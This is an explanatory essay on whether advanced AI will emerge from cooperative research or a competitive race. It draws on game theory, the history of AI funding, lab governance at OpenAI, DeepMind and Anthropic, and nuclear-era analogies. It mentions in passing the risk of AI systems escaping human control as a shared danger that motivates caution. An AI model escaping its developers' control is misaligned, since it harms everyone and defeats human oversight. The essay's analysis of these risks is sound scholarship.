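# Will advanced AI come from peaceful research or from a competitive power struggle?

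## What are the two expectations, and what would tell them apart?

Transformative AI, or advanced AI for short, is artificial intelligence able to change the economy, science and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect such systems disagree about what will drive their development. On the peaceful-research view, the main developers will be people who seek knowledge and general benefit and are able to work carefully. On the power-struggle view, they will be companies or states trying to get ahead of their rivals, or at least keep up. The disagreement affects how much care to expect from developers and which safety measures to rely on, since a measure that works among colleagues may be useless among enemies.

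A frontier developer is a company or project building the most capable AI models of its time. Its main material input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train, study and run those models. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, which current methods achieve only imperfectly. Precautions are steps that make AI safer but take time, require money or reduce capability, such as testing, alignment research, security against theft and delayed release. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call safety a tax on capability because checks and staged releases lower a project's risk but slow it down.

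Many authors use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks. Superintelligence would go well beyond that. Either would count as transformative. Competition becomes a race when arriving first brings a large extra reward, so that each party gains from speed. Two bakeries on one street compete, but they aren't in a race, because neither gets a large extra reward for baking first.

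### Why some expect a power struggle

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave an early and blunt statement of the power-struggle view in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if machines of greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought no one could prevent them. Even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it, he argued, work would continue because each advance in automation brings an advantage ("economic, military, even artistic") too compelling to give up. A law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge made the same argument against the engineer Eric Drexler, who had proposed to keep such machines safe by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge replied that rules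 strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that human competition would favour more dangerous ones.

The argument assumes that somebody able to build the machine will always be out of the law's reach, a premise Vinge did not defend. This was easier to believe in 1993. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage points out that frontier AI now depends on large, traceable stocks of compute and on a handful of chip suppliers, which gives inspectors something to look for. Vinge was also less fatalistic than his best-known lines suggest. He added that humans are "the initiators" and still have some freedom to set the conditions under which it all starts.

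Vinge had competitors of every kind in mind, but Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, was thinking mainly of states. He argued that the armed forces of powerful countries will not let private AI research proceed indefinitely unless they are very naive. He expected the US military to eventually confiscate the project from Google or Facebook if it was not already secretly ahead of them. Hostility between governments would then make each more willing to skimp on safety and to treat AI as a weapon. Tomasik also repeats an anecdote from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might block the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was no, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

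Tomasik acknowledged a weakness in the case. Rival teams keep safety insights from each other, which is bad, but they also keep capability insights secret, which slows everyone down and leaves more time. He could not tell which effect is larger.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument, covering both companies and armies. It describes an "AI race" in which nations and corporations feel they must build and deploy AI quickly to secure their positions and survive, although the result is worse for everybody. In one hypothetical example, military leaders believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without those weapons. The paper argues that such leaders may rationally accept the 10 per cent risk, even if it is a risk of human extinction.

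The figures are invented, but if the weapons removed all danger of defeat, the gamble would make sense for a leader who thinks extinction is less than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10 is 9.9). A leader who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should refuse. So the argument depends less on the odds than on how people in a conflict compare the two outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues have a point that people fighting a war often see it as a struggle for existence, which makes defeat seem almost as bad as extinction.

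More recent writers mostly sharpen this view. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a country months behind on AGI could be behind for good, a claim that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. Competitors who believe they could fall permanently behind have a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so the parties most willing to drop safety may build it first.

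### Why some expect peaceful research

The opposite hope is that a careful scientific community will set the norms. The clearest statement of this hope is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference on beneficial AI. The fifth, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The fourth calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers, and the last is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, and the founders of some leading AI companies began with similar aims.

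One argument for expecting peaceful research is that even selfish developers have reason to be careful, since an AI system that escapes control threatens them along with everyone else. Another is that the gains spread. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that comes second still benefits because it can adopt what the first has made. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, countries have little reason to race, and scientific habits such as checking one another's work can set the pace.

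All 23 principles describe what should happen, and none has a penalty attached. For *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) asked several people about the race-avoidance principle. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought it would be hard to enforce except through people accepting it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, was more hopeful, but said that the culture has to come first and that the AI community lacked cohesion because its members came from so many fields. The principle is the clearest statement of the peaceful hope, but it also partly supports the opposing view, because nobody writes a rule against cutting corners unless people are tempted to cut them.

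### Motives, incentives and control

Much of the dispute fails to separate developers' motives, the incentives they face, and who controls their work. Among the replies Conn collected, for example, the psychologist Joshua Greene blamed motives. He called cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness" and said the only reason to do it is that the benefits of racing go disproportionately to oneself. Elon Musk, whom Conn also quotes, blamed incentives, saying companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor who races will crush one who does not. Greene's explanation implies that the remedy is better people or a better culture, but if Musk is right, better people will behave in much the same way.

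A small example shows how far Musk's point applies. Abraham and colleagues model two countries, but the arithmetic is the same for two laboratories. Each must choose to take care or to hurry without knowing the other's choice. Suppose arriving first is worth 10 points and arriving second 2. If both work at the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If one hurries and the other takes care, the one that hurries arrives first three times in four. If either hurries, each loses 1 point because of the added risk of disaster. The expected results follow, with Laboratory 1's points first.

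| | Laboratory 2 takes care | Laboratory 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 takes care | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Laboratory 1 hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The 7, for instance, is three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, less 1 for the risk. By hurrying, Laboratory 1 gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival takes care, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival hurries. Hurrying is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both hurry and get 5, when they could both have had 6 by taking care.

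This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it after two suspects in separate cells who each do better by betraying the other. The outcome in which both hurry is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be good or bad, and a game can have several. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

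The points in the table need not stand for money or power. Suppose that both laboratories care only about humanity, but each trusts its own staff and values far more than its rival's. Then 10 and 2 are each laboratory's honest estimates of how well humanity will fare if it wins or if its rival does, and the table stays the same. Greene's diagnosis is therefore too narrow, because two benevolent teams that distrust each other can face the same dilemma as two greedy ones. (The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman includes a measure of this distrust, called enmity.) If each laboratory thought the other's success as good as its own, first and second place would be worth the same, and hurrying would bring only extra risk. Tomasik makes the same point about nations, arguing that a race would be pointless if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

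The trap also depends on the size of the danger. Hurrying against a careful rival adds 25 percentage points to a side's chance of gaining an extra 8 points, which is worth 2 points on average. Once the loss both sides bear from the risk exceeds 2 points, hurrying against a careful rival no longer makes sense. Both sides being careful then becomes a stable outcome, though both sides hurrying remains one too. People disagree about whether the danger in the real contest is that large.

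States face a related problem even when none of them wants to win anything. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew attention to the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Sarah Kreps, in the collection on the AGI race, treats ambiguity as central to the dilemma. States that cannot tell a defensive measure from an offensive one assume the worst, and AI is harder to judge than nuclear arms because there are no missiles to count. For example, an AI system that finds security holes in a country's own networks will also find them in a neighbour's.

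Some authors build the rivalry into their models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In the model, any state that pauses alone therefore loses security, and both states cut alignment work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both, so this result follows almost directly from assuming that governments consider only relative strength.

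The outcome also depends on who has control. A scientist's caution matters only while the scientist decides when to release a model. Investors, a board or a defence ministry may decide instead, and that change can alter the outcome even if nobody's motives change.

### Positions in between

Once motives, incentives and control come apart, several mixed positions open up, and they are probably more plausible than either pure view.

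One position is that benevolent developers will race reluctantly. They would rather go slowly, but they believe that others will not, and conclude that it is better for a careful team to lead than a careless one. Some developers' written policies already allow for this. Brundage noted in his 2025 chapter that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did so. On this position, developers will race even though the peaceful-research view is right about their intentions.

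Companies might also compete on safety. John Havens of the engineering body IEEE told Conn that firms which take safety standards seriously will find ways to build more trust, and that cutting corners on safety also means cutting innovation. If so, precautions partly help a company compete, and rivalry would lead companies to take more of them. This is most plausible when customers can notice a fault and are harmed by it themselves, as when a model leaks their data. It seems less plausible for the dangers that most worry Hendrycks and colleagues, because a loss of control would harm everybody and no single buyer pays extra to prevent it.

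A third possibility, roughly what Tomasik expected, is that peaceful research comes first and states take it over later. He thought this might not happen if AI improved too suddenly for governments to react, or if developers stayed hidden for long enough or moved to a country that protected them. He also thought a takeover could have benefits. A race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to compromise, and governments that recognised the problem might be able to halt private work.

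### Signs that would favour one view or the other

Both views make predictions about things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| What to watch | Peaceful research would predict | A power struggle would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Funders who can wait and who ask mainly for knowledge | Investors who need a return, or states that want an advantage |
| What developers publish | Methods and results, including failures | Little that a rival could use |
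| Costly precautions when a rival pulls ahead | They survive | Developers shorten, weaken or drop them |
| The role of governments | They fund research and set general rules | They choose the projects, the secrets and the pace |

Funding is easy to trace but can be misleading. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already funding a lot of public AI research when Tomasik wrote, so military funding does not prove that a project is military. The terms of the funding are more informative than its source. A grant that requires publications leaves much more room for delay than a large investment that must earn its return on schedule.

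Secrecy doesn't clearly distinguish the two expectations either, because careful people also keep secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an ideal future in which knowledge of how to build extremely dangerous systems stays as closely guarded as knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. The better test is whether developers share their safety methods while keeping their capability methods secret. Rivals in an all-out struggle would probably keep both secret.

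Whether developers keep their precautions is probably the most informative sign, since it tests incentives directly. But it is not very informative unless the precaution is a real burden and a rival has really advanced. A policy that permits a company to relax its safeguards shows only that its managers foresaw the pressure to do so. Their actions after a competitor's release show whether they gave in to it. Precautions that survive under a common rule, meaning a limit on development that binds every developer at once, are weak evidence for peaceful motives, because such a rule could keep precautions in place even among people with no goodwill.

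Government support for AI companies is easy to confuse with government direction of them. Brundage assumed in 2025 that private companies would keep the lead with growing state help, such as security assistance, subsidies and faster construction of data centres. This help would fit either view. If a government classified results or took command of a laboratory's staff, that would match Tomasik's prediction, but outsiders might not see it happen. Kreps lists published evaluations, the scale of compute and companies' disclosures about their models as things that rivals can track, while much of the real progress is in private code and data. The early years would also be hard to interpret, because on Tomasik's account they would look like peaceful research even if AI development ended in a power struggle.

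## Has AI so far come from open science or from rivalry?

### Military money and academic science

The first decades of AI looked like peaceful research, although the US armed forces funded most of it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected a well-chosen group to make significant progress in one summer. The foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing.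 Companies paid for their own researchers to attend.

Military funding soon replaced charitable funding. The Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J.C. Shaw that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at MIT in 1957, when the director of a military-funded laboratory verbally agreed to give them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. DARPA, then called ARPA, began funding AI on a much larger scale in 1962 and provided most of the country's AI funding into the 1990s.

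ARPA funded AI for military reasons but gave researchers wide freedom. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems. The National Research Council found that he funded such a broad range of work that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could ignore immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

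Historians disagree about how this money affected the science. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that ARPA drew AI into an impossible attempt to enclose the United States in a protective bubble of technology. The historian Thomas Haigh is less concerned in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research money in the 1950s, so AI's military funding was not unusual, and Haigh thinks of the field's founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the money to their own obsessions. McCarthy visited the Soviet Union five times in the 1960s, which would have been unlikely if he had been working on a secret weapon.

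Haigh's account holds only while the funder gives researchers wide freedom, and from 1969 ARPA had to give them less. That year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use. Many people at the time worried that the military dominated university science, but the amendment pushed researchers who kept their military funding towards more military work. Meanwhile the wider field grew. Haigh found that membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978, and many members worked outside the few laboratories that ARPA favoured.

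Even the applied programmes could be quite open. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it helped run annual tests on shared tasks. British and French laboratories took part alongside American contractors, and everyone quickly adopted the methods that worked best.

### The national race of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. The machines would run many processors in parallel, and engineers would program them in a language based on formal logic. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built the hardware, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based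 Information Processing* lists five models, one with 512 processors.

Many people in the West saw the project as an attempt to seize the lead in computing. The computer scientist David Warren wrote in his *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the perceived "threat" stimulated a British programme called Alvey and an American industrial consortium, MCC. The largest American response came from DARPA. Its *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence, for both national security and economic strength. DARPA chose three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle. It released the plan to the public without restriction, which a government in an all-out struggle probably would not do.

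Rivalry with Japan was only part of the reason for the programme. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, conceived it as a source of patronage for his fellow computer researchers. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, then sold it to Washington by connecting it to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Kahn was not simply being cynical, since he also believed that the nation that dominated information processing would lead the world in the next century. But he wanted the research anyway, and the race helped him get it. (DARPA commissioned this history and later withdrew its funding, and the historians never got full access to its files.)

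The National Research Council reports how the programme changed federal spending on AI research.

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied research | $62 million | $188 million |
| Defence share of basic research | 73% | 59% |

The race shifted the field toward applied work, which took most of the new money, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. But spending on basic research nearly doubled too.

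Neither country got what it wanted. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence, and that its managers later turned to high-performance computing. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that Japan's government was offering the Fifth Generation software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to the article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had missed many of its goals and had produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted.

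Some Japanese authors deny that Japan was ever racing. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project's main aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal. That claim is convenient, since the project failed commercially. But Warren, a British academic, also thought the project had in a real sense become an international research effort, and he counted institutes in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe as its overseas counterparts. The Americans were probably reacting partly to a race they had imagined.

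If so, the belief that a rival is racing can by itself lead a government to spend a billion dollars. The episode is a poor guide to what governments do when a lasting lead is possible, because neither project produced one.

### The open years

The methods behind today's AI came mostly from universities and company laboratories that published their findings. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their entry was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, and they trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. They published the method, and Google bought their small company a few months later.

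Companies then hired many academics and mostly let them keep publishing. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. DeepMind described AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, in the journal *Nature*. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a network design that lets a model weigh every word in a passage against every other word at once. The design made it much easier to spread training over many chips. Nearly all large language models now use some version of the transformer.

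Google gained a lot from this openness, because strong researchers wanted jobs where they could publish and outsiders improved its tools. But the openness also helped its competitors. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer in 2018, a year after Google published the design. A company that thought it was in a race for advanced AI would probably not have published it, so Google's managers either did not see a race or did not realise how valuable the transformer was.

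### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI's leaders expected to become less open long before competition became intense, and even their early openness was partly a tactic. In early 2016 Sutskever, one of the company's founders, wrote to Elon Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. In his view, the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

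The change came in steps, and at first OpenAI gave safety as the reason. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it, then released it that November. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports the chief executive's later view that the fears were overblown but led the company to release models gradually. In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but kept the model on its own servers. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would not disclose the model's size, training data or training compute, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape".

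Google also became less open with its research. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Google's head of AI research had told staff to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back some strategically important papers for six months.

It's hard to say how much of this secrecy came from caution and how much from competition. Concern about misuse may justify keeping a dangerous model private, but it's a weaker reason for hiding a model's size. A six-month delay is about the right length to protect a product launch, though it does little to permanently keep a dangerous idea from people who would misuse it.

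The rising cost of training also helped shift the development of notable AI models from universities to companies. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimates that, counting only compute, it cost about $900 to train the original transformer in 2017 and $78 million to train GPT-4 in 2023, more than 80,000 times as much. Its estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, also from 2023, is $191 million. In mid-2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers were already training models that cost about $1 billion. By the index's count, universities produced most of the notable machine-learning models until 2014, but only three in 2022, when companies produced 32. In 2024 companies produced nearly 90 per cent.

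Some AI companies still publish their work openly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar results and published its method. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing and can gain users and reputation, so some openness can survive commercial competition.

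### Three attempts to put careful people in charge

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all thought that advanced AI was dangerous and that careful people should build it. Each group adopted a safeguard to protect this aim from outside pressure.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems, especially in science. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders required that Google not use their technology for military purposes or surveillance, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders later sought a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google turned them down, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

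For a while, Google's own staff supported the condition against military use. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, ending the 2014 condition after about a decade. Hassabis, who had been among those who asked for the condition, was one of two executives who explained the change. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. That December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on its new AI platform for staff.

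OpenAI began as a response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project that would give the technology to the world through a non-profit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, in which former OpenAI employees and others opposed the company's restructuring, quotes the email. The founders announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit with no need to earn a return.

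OpenAI added a second safeguard in its 2018 charter. It was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the late stages of development, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise meant treating a careful rival's success as equal to its own, an attitude that removes any reason to hurry in the two-laboratory example of the previous section.

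But the clause left a lot to OpenAI's judgement, because the company decides which rivals are value-aligned and how close they are. The clause also applies only if a rival gets close before OpenAI does, so in a tight contest OpenAI never has to stop competing if it thinks it is level or slightly ahead. The open letter quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and that someone would probably do so during the current US president's term. If he was right, the founders had roughly this situation in mind, and OpenAI did not stand aside for any rival.

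The clause was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the company seems to rely on it less. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles does not mention stepping aside. OpenAI's *Our principles* instead says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation or require OpenAI to give up its own project. The company also describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be open about any changes to its principles.

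OpenAI moved away from a purely non-profit form earlier, mainly because it needed money. OpenAI says the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, while its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. In 2019 they created a subsidiary that could pay investors up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The non-profit's board kept legal control and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The board could not keep Altman out against the opposition of employees and investors, who had a great deal to lose, and he was back within five days.

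In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and turned the subsidiary into a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This weakened the safeguard, but the non-profit still appoints the board and holds about a quarter of the shares, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model.

Journalists have paid more attention to a smaller change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) and *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (The Week, 2026) both report that the company dropped "safely" from its mission. The Week's article traces the change to a tax form covering 2024. The 2023 version had also disclaimed any need for financial return. The deletion of "safely" is fairly weak evidence, because the charter's short statement of the mission never contained the word. The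 end of the profit cap is better evidence of the company's incentives.

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public-benefit corporation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the idea as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company would publish its safety methods and attract the best staff by its conduct, so that others would have to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the theory, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. He also concedes its main weakness, which is that a company at the front speeds up the whole field even as it gains more influence over the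 others.

Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust still existed when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Fortune reported that it now elects most of the board, while a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders better than OpenAI's structure protected its non-profit from investors, but it leaves a lot to the founders' judgement. Formal powers can also prove weaker in practice than on paper, as OpenAI's board found when it tried to remove its chief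 executive.

The foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were linked partly by distrust. Altman did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to develop advanced AI first. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they wanted to do the work differently. Each group meant to make AI development more careful, and each added another well-funded competitor.

### Capture or division of labour?

One reading of this history is that scientists did the early work in the open and for peaceful ends, and that rivalry took over when the work became valuable and investors and governments took control of it. The main evidence is that the safeguards weakened. Google dropped its military pledge and cited global competition, OpenAI's non-profit gave up much of its control in exchange for capital, and both companies published less as their products became more valuable.

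The other reading is that open research produced the science and rivalry scaled it up. The neural network of 2012 and the transformer both came from people who published their methods, and competition then brought in the money for chips. The 1980s fit this reading quite well, since fear of Japan also increased funding for basic science. It also explains why nobody built GPT-4 at a university. The compute alone would have cost more than half of everything donors had given OpenAI, by OpenAI's own count.

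The second reading seems better for the period up to about 2019. It also avoids the first reading's mistaken assumption that there was once a peaceful field to capture. Military agencies paid for AI almost from the start, and Altman's first email about OpenAI was about beating Google. But the second reading is too optimistic about the years since then. Companies now keep much of the science to themselves, so the division of labour in which they competed over chips and products while the science remained public no longer holds. They also decide when to release the most capable models, a kind of control that the founders' safeguards were supposed to limit.

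It is harder to judge whether it had to happen this way. Private donors were never likely to give billions of dollars a year, but governments could have. European states had jointly funded particle physics at CERN, and DARPA had once committed $1 billion to machine intelligence on much weaker evidence that it would work. When OpenAI was looking for money in the late 2010s, Microsoft offered to fund it, but no government made a comparable offer to an open laboratory.

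## What happened with earlier powerful technologies?

AI laboratories took about a decade to move from open publication towards secrecy. Nuclear physicists made a similar change in about eighteen months.

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it would set off a chain reaction that might power a city or destroy one. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared something like this since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists suspected he wanted to make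 money from the patent and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, first answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to abide by the majority's wishes. To let scientists keep credit for their discoveries, the proposed pact had them still send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. A rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, as did Niels Bohr and two prominent British physicists, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused.

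Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. But Weart found that his team also had competitive reasons to publish. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented secrecy pact, and expected to lose credit, and perhaps funding for nuclear power, if others published first. They had probably also seen a news release that wrongly credited Americans with their discovery. Joliot was in much the same position as a laboratory that hurries because it expects its rival to hurry, even though he was not trying to build a weapon.

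In April 1939 his team published an estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started official research programmes. Open publication is a sign of peaceful research, but in this case it helped start a military rivalry.

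American physicists accepted secrecy only in June 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium, and a committee of physicists withheld the sensitive ones without government involvement. One withheld result was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Weart thinks withholding this result might have changed the war. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. The secrecy also misled allied scientists in Britain, who thought carbon unpromising too.

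Scientists, many of them refugees from fascism, started the American atomic bomb effort and had to press a slow government to take it seriously. Their main argument was that Germany might build a bomb first. By 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion. The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to work. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind the Germans were.

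Work at Los Alamos did not slow down when Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first bomb test. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had already left the project in late 1944 because the German threat had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. He later wrote that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would end the war with Japan or worried about their careers. Fear of a rival had been necessary to start the project, but by then other motives could keep it going. The scientists had also lost control over how the bomb would be used. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms. Seventy scientists signed the petition, but it never reached President Truman.

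The Manhattan Project took at least one precaution against a disaster that would have harmed everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that it would not. This supports the argument that even rivals have selfish reasons to be careful. But the check took only some physicists' time, so it is weak evidence about whether the project would have accepted a long delay.

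After the war, governments briefly considered giving the technology up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Several discuss the American plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in 1946. An international body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, an idea that some proposals for a joint AI project revive. Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

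Hatz reviews works that attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. According to one of them, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Fairer terms might not have saved it, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Countries did not agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

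### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite. Many Americans came to believe their country was falling dangerously behind. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) shows how far official estimates of the Soviet missile force fell over the next four years.

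| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

Analysts later decided that even the last figure was somewhat high, and historians usually put the true number at about four.

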